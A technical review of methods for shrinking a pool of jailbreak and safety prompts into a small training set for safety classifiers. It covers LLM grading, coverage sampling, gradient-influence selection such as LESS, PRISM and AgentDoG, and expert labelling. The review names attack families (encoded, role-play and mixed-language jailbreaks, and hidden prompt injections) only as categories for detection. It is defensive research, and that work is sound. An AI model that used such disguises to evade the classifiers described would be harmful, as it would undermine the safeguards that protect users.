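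Each example in the resulting set pairs a request with reasoning and a safe answer instead of a verdict, so the set trains a reasoning model to respond safely, not a classifier. Training on it raised the average share of safe responses across five models by 40 percentage points. The team also trained the two smallest models on 1,000 examples with medium grades, and the share of safe responses was 11.9 points lower than with the top-graded set. The grades therefore distinguish more useful examples from less useful ones, but without a comparison to 1,000 random examples from the same pool, their advantage over random selection is unknown.

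GPT-4o graded DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answer, and a request was kept only if DeepSeek-R1 had handled it well. If a disguise tricks DeepSeek-R1 into a harmful reply, or if it can't decode a cipher, the response gets a low grade and the request is dropped. This filter would therefore remove successful attacks more often than failed ones. That is an inference from the procedure, because the team balanced its set by source and harm category and did not track attack families. Balancing protects a rare family only if its prompts come from a small source or belong to a small category.

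Because STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, models trained on it refused too many harmless requests that looked risky. Adding up to 915 harmless variants of STAR-1's own prompts raised the share of such requests that two of the models answered from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, but lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.0 to 90.3 percent. The equivalent problem in a classifier is a high false-positive rate, so a quality filter for a classifier's training pool has to grade the safe prompts as carefully as the attacks.

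### Would a disguised attack get a low grade?

A judge used to condense a classifier's training pool would grade the prompt itself. Many attacks contain encoded text, random-looking suffixes or a mixture of languages, so a judge that rewards clear and fluent prose could rank them near the bottom.

The closest measurement is in *Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning* (Nguyen and He, 2025), which used QuRating, a language model fine-tuned to judge text quality, to grade ordinary questions with answers attached. QuRating ranked a question asking in English for the meaning of a Chinese word above only 7 percent of the dataset, and a long, fluent passage about Cypriot art above 98 percent.

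The result depends on the quality measure. Another common filter keeps texts with low perplexity, meaning those that a language model predicts well. This filter would probably keep the question with the Chinese word, which had a lower perplexity than about 70 percent of the dataset. It would probably drop a short English question about vowels, whose perplexity was among the highest.

These are single harmless questions, so we can only infer that disguised attacks would score as low quality. That is plausible for judges whose scores depend on style, but a strong judge that recognises a cipher might rate the prompt as valuable.

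A team can check how its own judge scores the rare family by grading the family's 100 prompts and comparing their scores with those of the rest of the pool. The perfect-score rule in STAR-1 kept about 6 percent of the examples. If a similar rule keeps none of the 100, the family is lost from the training set. The grading instructions should tell the judge to assess whether the label is correct and whether the attack would work, and to ignore spelling, fluency and language.

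### Measuring how far one example moves the weights

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DONOD*, look for low-quality examples without an outside judge. They update an existing language model on one example at a time and compare the weights of its output layer before ($W$) and after ($W'$):

$$\text{NOD} = \lVert W - W' \rVert \qquad \text{DON} = \lVert W \rVert - \lVert W' \rVert$$

NOD is the distance the weights move, and DON is positive if the weights shrink overall. For instance, if an example changed a model's only two weights from (3, 4) to (3, 3), NOD would be 1 and DON about 0.76. The method prefers examples with a high DON and a low NOD, on the theory that smaller weights generalise better and that a large change suggests a noisy or mislabelled example.

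The method takes roughly one pass of each example through the model. Processing a set of school maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 18 minutes on one GPU. The team read the rejected examples and found wrong and incomplete answers, faulty questions, overlong reasoning about easy questions, and problems that were too difficult.

That last category may include rare attacks. Hu and colleagues justify dropping examples with a high NOD by arguing that a pretrained model is unlikely to meet anything fundamentally new in fine-tuning. A new attack technique is an exception, and it may move the weights a lot because the model has something to learn from it.

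DONOD's measured advantage over random selection is also narrow. With 5 percent of a logic dataset, the model averaged 28.9 percent across all test tasks using examples selected by DONOD and 26.4 percent using a random set of the same size. On logic, the skill the data was meant to teach, the scores were 20.9 and 20.5 percent. Most of the gain came from instruction-following tests.

### Covering the whole pool

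Coverage rules are meant to select prompts of every kind, regardless of difficulty or quality. They compare prompts by their embedding vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but a two-dimensional map of ten prompts, with similar prompts close together, is enough to show how the rules differ.

| Prompts | Positions |
|---|---|
| Four plain harmful requests | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
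| Four role-play attacks | (6,0), (7,0), (6,1), (7,1) |
| One encoded attack | (1,8) |
| One piece of junk, such as a pasted error log | (9,8) |

The k-means clustering algorithm divides the points into a chosen number of clusters, minimising the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. The builder then samples from each cluster. In the best division of this map into two clusters, one contains the encoded attack and the plain requests, and the other contains the junk and the role-play attacks. If the builder draws two prompts from each cluster, the encoded attack has a 40 percent chance of being selected. With four clusters, the encoded attack and the junk each have their own cluster, so drawing one prompt from each cluster is certain to select both.

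In the pool of 100,000, a thousand clusters would hold 100 prompts each on average. If the vectors reflect technique, the rare family may form its own cluster, which guarantees it one place in the condensed set. If they mainly reflect topic, its prompts may be scattered over 100 clusters, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection in each. The expected number of places is then one, the same as with random selection. Using separate vectors for the request and the wrapper makes it more likely that the family will form its own cluster.

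**Greedy k-centre selection** begins with any prompt and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything chosen so far:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \in \text{pool}} \; \min_{c \in \text{chosen}} d(x, c)$$

If selection starts at (0,0) on the map, the junk is chosen next because it is the farthest point, 12.0 away. The encoded attack follows, 8.0 from its nearest chosen point, and then the role-play attack at (7,1), 7.1 from its nearest chosen point. A set of three therefore contains the starting point, the junk and the encoded attack but no role-play, although role-play makes up four of the ten prompts.

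K-centre selection keeps outliers, whether they are rare attacks or junk. If 2,000 isolated scraps of broken text remain after cleaning, they could take most of the 1,000 places. The method therefore suits a well-cleaned pool, and a person should read what it picks. For example, the builder can select 1,300 prompts and discard the junk by hand.

Zheng and colleagues describe k-centre selection as computationally demanding because it needs the distance between every pair of examples, about five billion distances for this pool. The greedy version only compares each newly chosen prompt with the pool, which takes 100 million distances to choose 1,000 prompts.

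Zheng and colleagues support coverage by extending an earlier proof that a model's error on the pool stays small if every example lies close to a kept one. The proof assumes that labels change gradually with distance. This can fail in safety data, where a kept cake question could count as covering the bomb question even though their labels are opposite. As with duplicate removal, treating safe and unsafe prompts separately addresses the problem.

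Facility location, another coverage rule, minimises the average distance to the nearest kept prompt, whereas k-centre tries to limit the largest distance. *SubZeroCore* (2025) combines facility location with a measure of local density and selects without training a model on the pool. Its greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible value of its coverage objective. However, minimising an average does little to ensure that outliers are kept. Bringing 10,000 common prompts 0.01 closer each to their nearest kept prompt reduces the total distance by 100, while keeping the isolated encoded attack on the map would reduce it by only about 7.

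Nguyen and He use a simpler rule. They represent each text by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset, and measure its distance from a central point. If the condensed set will have more than 1,500 examples, they sample evenly across bands of distance. Otherwise they keep the farthest examples. The calculation takes seconds and needs neither labels nor a trained model. The rule would probably favour encoded prompts, but also gibberish, because both consist of rare strings. The evidence for keeping the farthest examples comes from pools of fewer than 4,000, so it is weak support for using the rule to cut 100,000 examples to 1,000.

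### Random selection at the same size

Nguyen and He also tested the difficulty scores on text by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, on 30 percent of the data from each of six tasks. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation where 0 means no better than chance.

| Task and pool size | Random | EL2N | Margin | Forgetting | CCS | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
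| RTE, inference (2,490) | 54.8 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| MRPC, paraphrase (3,670) | 75.0 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| CoLA, grammar (8,550) | 36.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 36.9 | 43.4 |
| SST-2, sentiment (67,300) | 89.5 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| SWAG, common sense (73,500) | 62.9 | 28.1 | 23.8 | 53.2 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| QNLI, question answering (105,000) | 85.3 | 66.5 | 42.7 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

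On five of the six tasks, keeping the hardest examples was clearly worse than random selection. QNLI is the most relevant to a safety classifier because it also has two labels and about 100,000 examples. Training on its lowest-margin examples gave 42.7 percent accuracy, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that many of these examples contradict the general pattern, so the model learned the opposite.

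CCS was much better than random selection on images, but on these six tasks it was worse on four and less than a point better on the other two. Nguyen and He's distance rule beat random selection on all six, though by less than a point on four. None of these tasks involves attacks, but they are closer to safety classification than image tasks are, and the results give little reason to expect a large gain from a difficulty score.

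Random selection is therefore the baseline that any other rule has to beat at the same size. The comparison needs more than one random set because results vary between draws. On MRPC, three runs with random selection had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, more than the gap between random selection and CCS. Random selection also keeps the pool's mix, so the rare family still makes up, on average, only one in 1,000 selected examples. The last column below combines measured results with inferences about how each rule would treat attacks.

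| Rule | Needs a label on every prompt? | Needs a trained model? | What it tends to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | No | Small families, by chance |
| Hardest first (EL2N, forgetting, margin) | Yes | Yes, trained on the pool | Typical, easy prompts; with raw forgetting counts, also attacks the model never learned |
| CCS | Yes | Yes, trained on the pool | The hardest prompts, including poorly learned rare attacks |
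| Grading by a language model | Only if the judge checks labels | Yes, an existing judge | Probably garbled, encoded and mixed-language prompts |
| DONOD | Yes | Yes, an existing language model | Faulty examples, very difficult ones and possibly new techniques |
| Samples from each cluster | No | Usually an existing embedding model | Small families scattered over large clusters |
| Greedy k-centre | No | Usually an existing embedding model | Most prompts from dense groups; keeps junk |
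| Facility location | No | Usually an existing embedding model | Isolated prompts |
| Distance from the centre, farthest first | No | No | Prompts with common wording; keeps gibberish |

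## Selecting examples by their influence on a target behaviour

Influence-based selection starts from what the finished classifier should catch, whereas difficulty, quality and coverage describe only a prompt or its place in the pool. The builder collects a small set of examples that show the desired behaviour (the target set), and a program estimates how far each candidate in the pool would move the model towards that behaviour. The top-scoring candidates become the condensed set. SAFELENS used such scores differently, to remove mislabelled videos.

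### From gradients to a ranking

A model's loss on an example measures its error. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each of the model's weights, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. A training step on a candidate $z$ moves the weights a short way against the gradient of $z$, which changes the loss on a target $t$ by roughly

$$\Delta \ell(t) \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell(t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

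where $\eta$ is the step size and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on the candidate lowers the loss on the target.

Suppose a model has two weights and the target's gradient is (2, 1). A candidate with gradient (3, 1) scores 7, and one with (1, −1) scores 1. A candidate with (−2, 1) scores −3, so training on it would make the model worse on the target.

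For the pool of 100,000 prompts, the procedure is:

1. Choose a target set, perhaps 160 prompts with correct verdicts.
2. Compute the gradient of each target and combine them into one direction.
3. Compute the gradient of every candidate and score how well it aligns with that direction.
4. Keep the 1,000 candidates with the highest scores.

The third step takes the most compute, because it runs a forward and backward pass on every candidate in the pool. It also needs a label for each candidate, so this method doesn't reduce labelling.

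### LESS

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) made the procedure practical for large language models. They had about 270,000 instructions with answers and wanted the 5 percent that would most improve a chat model at a given skill.

A gradient depends on the model's current weights, which depend on training data that nobody has chosen yet. To solve this, the team first trained the model on a random 5 percent of the pool for four passes and computed gradients at the end of each pass. They kept the gradients small by training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. For 100,000 prompts and four checkpoints, this takes 3.3 billion numbers, or about 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. When a new attack appears, a team can reuse these stored gradients and only has to compute gradients for the new targets and rank the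 pool again.

Xia and colleagues also replaced the plain product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, and the plain product favoured them so heavily that the trained model got worse. One-word verdicts are all about the same length, but the problem could return if the training examples include written reasons.

How LESS handles subtasks matters most for rare attacks. LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask, such as one language, and ranks each candidate by its highest score on any subtask. If each attack family is its own subtask, a candidate can score well by helping just one family, even one with few targets. If the builder puts a rare family into a broad "jailbreaks" subtask, averaging dilutes that family's gradients.

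Models trained on the selected 5 percent often outperformed models trained on everything, and selections made with a small model also worked for larger ones. A later independent comparison, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. The researchers trained Llama 2 on between 500 and 10,000 selected examples for five tasks. Of the representations they tested, only gradients gave a measure of closeness to the targets that reliably predicted a lower loss on them. But a lower loss did not always bring better test scores, and random subsets often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the subsets were larger.

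Nayak and colleagues also compared rules for choosing examples once the gradients were available. LESS's highest-score rule gave the worst loss on three of the five tasks. For small sets, the best rule tended to be round-robin, which takes the most similar remaining candidate for each target in turn until the set is full. This advantage did not hold uniformly when the team switched to another candidate pool. Like the round-robin rule, *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps a separate score for every pair of candidate and target instead of reducing them to one number per candidate.

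### PRISM: pairing right and wrong answers

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, changed the way the targets combine into a direction. Each target is a prompt $q$ with two responses, one right and one wrong. For an encoded attack, these could be "unsafe" and "safe". The method first measures how strongly the model already prefers the right response:

$$\pi_q = \frac{\bar{p}(\text{right} \mid q)}{\bar{p}(\text{right} \mid q) + \bar{p}(\text{wrong} \mid q)}$$

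Here $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens, so a long response isn't penalised for its length. A value of 0.9 means the model strongly favours the right answer, and 0.1 means it strongly favours the wrong one.

For each pair, the program subtracts the gradient of the wrong response from the gradient of the right one. It then averages these differences over the target set $Q$, with $\pi_q$ as the weight:

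$$g_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q \left( g_q^{\text{right}} - g_q^{\text{wrong}} \right)$$

A candidate's score measures how well its own gradient aligns with this direction:

$$s(z) = g_z^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{target}}$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so the team approximated it.

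Lin and colleagues compared PRISM with LESS and random selection on the same kind of pool that Xia and colleagues used. They again kept 5 percent, or about 13,500 examples. The table averages their results over four models.

| Test | Random | LESS | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, factual knowledge | 60.1 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| BBH, hard reasoning | 57.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| TyDi QA, questions in several languages (F1) | 57.6 | 60.8 | 64.0 |
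| MATH-500, mathematics | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.8 |

PRISM clearly leads only on TyDi QA. On MMLU and BBH, it scores within a point of random selection and slightly below LESS. Random selection beats PRISM on MMLU for two of the four models.

The team also tested the method on a task much closer to safety classification. From a private pool of about 2,000 safety examples, they selected between 20 and 80 percent, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection and tested it on ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent trajectories. Every selection gave a higher F1 score than the full pool, and the best one used 40 percent of it, or about 800 examples. Because this is only a 2.5-fold reduction, it provides little evidence about cutting 100,000 prompts to 1,000. The F1 scores appear only in a chart, and the 40 percent selection was the best of several sizes compared on the test set itself, so its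 score probably overstates the method's benefit.

### AgentDoG 1.5: about 1,000 agent trajectories

*AgentDoG 1.5* uses the PRISM weighting to train a classifier for agent trajectories. Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory generated the pool from a taxonomy that classifies each trajectory by where the risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm follows. For each trajectory, the pipeline draws one category of each kind, sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely and picks a set of tools. A language model writes an outline that marks the exact point where the risk enters, then expands it into a full interaction. A script checks the format of the tool calls, and another model checks that the agent's behaviour fits the assigned labels. GPT-5.4 adds a written rationale to each example.

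The team next applied what it calls soft balancing. It counted the examples in each category and combination of categories, removed some from the overrepresented ones, and kept rare cases if clear evidence in the trajectory supported their labels. This rule is sensible for rare attacks because it preserves them without filling small categories with doubtful examples.

But the team balanced the categories before the final cut. They then kept the 1,000 or so examples with the highest influence scores, and the published procedure includes no second check of the categories. The pool covered 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 kinds of harm, which allow 3,465 combinations. About 1,000 examples must leave most of these combinations empty, and the influence ranking determines which ones.

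The table compares the 4-billion-parameter models with GPT-5.4 on two sets of agent trajectories. All figures are percentages, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. The "unified" version is a single model trained to give both the verdict and the three diagnostic labels.

| Model | R-Judge accuracy | R-Judge recall | ATBench accuracy | ATBench recall | ATBench false-positive rate |
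|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 73.7 | 87.1 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 81.0 | 81.9 | 45.9 | 20.7 | 29 |
| AgentDoG 1.0 | 91.8 | 98.5 | 64.0 | 88.9 | 61 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 | 35 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, unified | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 19 |

Coming within about a point of GPT-5.4's accuracy is a strong result for a small model trained on 1,000 examples. But on ATBench, version 1.5 was more accurate than version 1.0 because it raised far fewer false alarms, while its recall was 8.6 points lower. The ATBench comparison with GPT-5.4 also favours the small model, because the benchmark and the training data share a taxonomy and were built by the same method.

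### How much of the result comes from selection?

The published results aren't enough to answer this. AgentDoG 1.0 used Qwen3 as its base model, while version 1.5 used the newer Qwen3.5, which already scored 81.0 percent on R-Judge before any training. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached only 75.5 percent on R-Judge. Version 1.5 also added the GPT-5.4 rationales. Reinforcement learning is less likely to explain the safe and unsafe verdicts, since the team describes using it only for the model that diagnoses the type of risk.

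The paper does not isolate the effect of selection. That would require a comparison it does not include, with the same base model and rationales trained separately on the whole pool, on 1,000 random examples and on the 1,000 selected ones.

It also omits the size of the raw pool, so readers can't calculate how much the selection reduced it. The paper does describe a cut from 32,787 examples to 28,705, but that was the finished classifier filtering a separate dataset for training agents. PRISM's private pool came from the same laboratory and held about 2,000 examples. If AgentDoG 1.5 started from a similar pool, the selection only roughly halved it, but neither paper reports that it used one.

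### The preference weight and missed attacks

PRISM gives the least weight to the targets that the model gets wrong. For gradients of equal size, an attack with $\pi = 0.1$ counts one ninth as much as one with $\pi = 0.9$.

Lin and colleagues justify this by arguing that a behaviour close to what the model already does responds readily to training, while a distant one gives only weak guidance, so a small budget should go where it has the most effect. They derive the weight from a reward, the average of $-\log(1-\pi_q)$, and prove that, for a small change in the model, their direction raises this reward at least as much as equal weighting does.

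The proof holds for that reward, but it is an odd reward for a classifier. Raising $\pi$ from 0.90 to 0.95 on an attack the classifier already flags adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.50, the edge of detection, on a missed attack adds only 0.59. If the builder instead maximised the average of $\log \pi_q$, which is closer to ordinary training, the weight would be $1-\pi_q$ and missed attacks would count most. Within each subtask, LESS also tends to give missed attacks more weight, because its targets use the ordinary loss, whose gradient is larger when a one-word verdict is wrong.

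The make-up of the target set separately affects which examples are selected. In an unweighted average over targets, an attack family with 90 targets has nine times the weight of a family with ten.

The next table shows both effects for a classifier that answers in one word. It assumes that the model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 on a common family and 0.1 on a rare one, that the two families have unrelated gradients, and that $H$ makes no difference. The length of the candidate's own gradient also matters, because PRISM doesn't scale these gradients to equal length. A candidate that the model gets wrong has a larger gradient, which favours the rare family.

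| Targets, common and rare | Weighting | Score of a common candidate | Score of a rare candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Equal | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 50 and 50 | By $\pi$ | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 90 and 10 | Equal | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 90 and 10 | By $\pi$ | 0.081 | 0.009 |

With equal numbers of targets, the preference weight cancels the advantage that missed attacks would otherwise have. If nine tenths of the targets come from the common family, the weight does more harm, and every common candidate outscores every rare one (last row). Step 4 keeps only the top of the ranking, and the pool has far more than 1,000 common attacks, so no rare attacks would be kept.

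This argument is based on the formula rather than an experiment, and real cases will be less stark. Families often share features, so training on one can help another. A rare attack may also be easy for the model to recognise, and so have a high weight. $\pi$ also varies much less when the responses are long, because it uses the average probability per token. If the right answer averages 0.5 per token and the wrong one 0.6, then $\pi$ is 0.45, even though at 100 tokens the model assigns the wrong answer about 80 million times the probability of the right one. AgentDoG 1.5 trained on written rationales, so if its target responses were also long, the weighting may have changed its ranking only slightly.

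The direct evidence for the weight comes from a different task. Lin and colleagues looked for training examples to remove because they had made a model dishonest. Without the weight, the ranking was less accurate in all eight settings. The targets in that task are bad behaviours that the model has already learned, so it makes sense to concentrate on the strongest, whereas a model that misses an attack has not yet learned to detect it.

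AgentDoG 1.5 doesn't show whether rare attacks survived the final cut, because it doesn't report recall for each risk source before or after it. The paper could have done so, since every unsafe trajectory in ATBench is labelled with its risk source. It does report overall recall and how often the model identifies the right risk source (75.2 percent, against 33.6 percent for GPT-5.4).

### Building the target set

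If the target set has no examples of an attack family, training examples from that family score well only if they happen to help with other targets. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the target set carry over into the selected data and that poorly specified targets may exclude useful minority patterns. The problem also arises outside safety. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to balance influence-based selection across several skills.

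A safer design gives every family the same number of targets and never averages across families. With ten attack targets for each of the eight families and 80 safe targets, round-robin selection gives each target about six of the 1,000 places. The rare family's targets fill about 62 places, compared with one place in a proportional cut. Some of those 62 may go to attacks from other families with similar gradients, so the team still has to count how many of the selected examples belong to the rare family.

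Safe targets matter as much as attacks. AgentDoG 1.5 describes target pairs that contrast a response that spots a risk with one that misses it. For a classifier with one-word verdicts, a target set made only of attacks would probably favour any example that makes the answer "unsafe" more likely, whatever the prompt, which would raise the false-positive rate. Including safe prompts in the same wrappers as the attacks is the natural way to counter this.

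The targets also have to stay out of the test set, because the selection has already adapted the training data to them. For MATH-500, Lin and colleagues used a fifth of the problems as targets and tested on the rest. In a rare family with 100 prompts, ten can serve as targets. But once the team has identified a family's prompts, it could reserve places for them without computing a gradient. Influence scores are more useful for searching the prompts tagged "unknown" in the inventory, which may include more examples of the family.

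## How many labels are needed, and which examples experts should label

Influence and difficulty scores need a label on every candidate, but a team that has just taken 100,000 prompts from its logs has no labels. Active learning spends a small labelling budget on the examples that should improve the model most. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee et al., 2025) describes it as a loop of choosing examples, labelling them and retraining, which starts with a rough model and ends when the budget runs out or the model stops improving. The usual rules choose examples that the model is uncertain about, examples unlike those already labelled, or a mixture of the two.

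### Google's loop for ads

Krause and Chang used a loop of this kind to go from 100,000 crowdsourced labels to fewer than 500 expert labels. The loop starts with a language model that is given only a prompt describing the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and perhaps a few examples.

1. The model labels every ad as clickbait or benign.
2. A program clusters the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, the ads labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confused.
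3. Within each overlap, the program finds pairs of ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many for the experts to read, it favours pairs that cover more of the space.
4. Experts label these pairs. A random part of their labels goes into fine-tuning the model and the rest into evaluating it.
5. The retrained model starts the next round. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

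People read the ads only in step 4, so the size of the pool hardly affects how much they have to label. Krause and Chang say the process can handle hundreds of billions of examples.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Even policy experts disagree about many ads, so the team did not treat any label as the truth. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

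$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose two raters each flag 40 of 100 prompts. They both flag 32 prompts and both pass 52, so $p_o$ is 0.84. By chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the prompts. Kappa is therefore 0.32 / 0.48, or 0.67.

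Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If 5 percent of ads are clickbait, a model that labels every ad benign matches the experts' labels 95 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero. Krause and Chang note that people generally consider a kappa above 0.4 acceptable and one above 0.8 exceptionally good.

### What the ads experiment found

The team fine-tuned two small Gemini models on two tasks, one harder than the other. The table gives kappa values, except in the last two rows.

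| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdsourced labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Same model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Same model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Expert-labelled examples for fine-tuning | about 400 | about 250 |
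| Expert-labelled examples for evaluation | about 250 | about 150 |

The smaller model gained essentially nothing on either task. It got the same result from a few hundred labels, but a kappa of 0.13 is so close to chance that matching it means little. The larger model improved on both tasks, by 55 to 65 percent in relative terms, but still ended far below the experts.

The evaluation examples came from the same borderline pairs as the training examples, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary ads, most of which are easier. The scores are also imprecise, because with 150 evaluation examples a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15.

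Cutting 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450 is a reduction by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to Google's production systems, which use larger models. Krause and Chang say these systems needed up to four orders of magnitude less data, but they give no dataset sizes, tasks or scores for them. A team planning its own labelling should first check that its model is large enough to benefit, and then plan for a reduction by a factor of hundreds.

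### Do borderline examples help or add noise?

Google's loop selects borderline examples, but Sharma and colleagues warn that harmless prompts near the boundary add noise. Label accuracy probably explains much of the difference, since experts read every borderline ad Google used.

If the crowd and the experts each called about 40 percent of the curated ads violations, the kappa values imply that the crowd's labels differed from the experts' on 20 percent of the ads in the easier task and 28 percent in the harder one. Two experts differed from each other on about 10 percent. Krause and Chang also report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, although results on their harder task improved at 0.78.

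*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports similar evidence from classifiers that remove unwanted text from a language model's pretraining data. Deliberately corrupting the labels made the filtering substantially worse. Classifiers that judged individual tokens still generalised well from poor labels, but those that judged whole documents did not, and most safety classifiers are closer to the second kind because they judge whole prompts.

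Anthropic's own results don't suggest that training on safe examples about sensitive subjects inherently hurts a classifier. Sharma and colleagues generated harmless training data from a written list of permitted topics, and including it improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40 percent compared with using only a fixed pool of benign text. In preliminary tests, they also reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that an earlier version of the classifier had tended to flag.

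Still, label accuracy may not be the only cause of the result. Google tested on borderline ads, which favours a model trained on borderline ads, and the share of positive examples in the training set also rose from 5 to 40 percent. To separate these causes, a team could train one model on 500 borderline prompts with expert labels, another on the same prompts with crowd labels, and a third on 500 random prompts with expert labels, keeping the proportion of attacks equal. Krause and Chang don't report such a comparison.

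### A few dozen examples and a large model's features

Teams can use even fewer labels if they leave a language model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its internal activations. The language model already separates many kinds of text, so the labels are needed only to identify which separation matters.

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early classifier built on the activations at one layer of a language model. The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight and adds up the weighted values. With half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it has 897 trainable numbers. After 15 training examples, it separated safe from unsafe prompts with an F1 score of 0.87, against 0.82 for GPT-4o, a leading general model at the time. For prompt injections, it passed GPT-4o's score of 0.92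 after 55 examples.

Those figures are for a layer in the middle of the model. With the last layer, the injection classifier needed 1,000 examples to outperform GPT-4o. Sawtell and colleagues could compare layers on a test set of about 1,700 examples, but a team with only 55 labels can't choose its layer that way.

In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to detect instructions hidden in documents. Its inputs were activations and gradients from the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 50 training documents, half of them containing an inserted instruction, accuracy was above 95 percent, even when the test documents and instructions came from different datasets than the training ones. With 200 training documents, accuracy reached 99.6 percent on the same datasets and 96.9 percent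 on different ones.

Replacing the model with the base version of Llama, which has had no training in following instructions, lowered accuracy to between 69 and 74 percent. The 50 examples were enough for the original model because it had already learned to react to instructions.

However, the attacks in both tests were quite uniform. Sawtell and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from the part of the SALAD dataset that had not been modified to get past filters, and their safe prompts from chatbot logs. The classifier could therefore score well partly by telling the two sources apart, and it faced few disguised attacks. All their injections came from one dataset.

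Wen and colleagues inserted plain instructions into Wikipedia and news articles. One of their two instruction sources had only 75 instructions across 15 attack types. They didn't build a test around documents that contain harmless instructions, such as manuals and recipes, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee coverage of all attack strategies. Fifty examples can teach a classifier one distinction that the language model already makes, but that is too few to include one for each of the 80 combinations of topic and attack family in the inventory.

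### When cheap labels beat human ones

Cheap labels are sometimes better value. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model first narrowed about 278,000 comments to 25,974 that concerned immigration. Crowd workers then labelled 5,000 of these, 1,200 for evaluation and 3,800 for training. The training labels cost $316. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, which left 24,774 training examples after the team removed the evaluation comments.

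The table shows macro F1, averaged over ten runs, for four small language models fine-tuned on these labels.

| Model | 530 GPT-5.2 labels, random | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | 3,800 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.740 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.726 |
| gbert-base | 0.701 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.735 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.725 |

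On three of the four models, 24,774 cheap labels worked better than 3,800 human labels. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did about as well overall as the human labels.

This contradicts Google's result less than it seems to. Each of the 3,800 human labels came from a single crowd worker, and pairs of workers had an average kappa of 0.47, which is within the range of Google's crowd labels. Neither experiment compares cheap model labels with labels from experts who agree at a kappa of 0.8. Also, unlike disguised attacks, the comments weren't written to fool a language model.

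The wording of the question greatly affected how many comments GPT-5.2 labeled hostile. When Hakimi and colleagues asked it directly whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it labeled 30.2 percent of the pool as hostile. When they asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, it labeled 21.8 percent as hostile, almost the same share as in the human evaluation set. A team that labels jailbreaks could similarly ask what the prompt requests once the wrapper is removed, and then whether that request breaks the policy.

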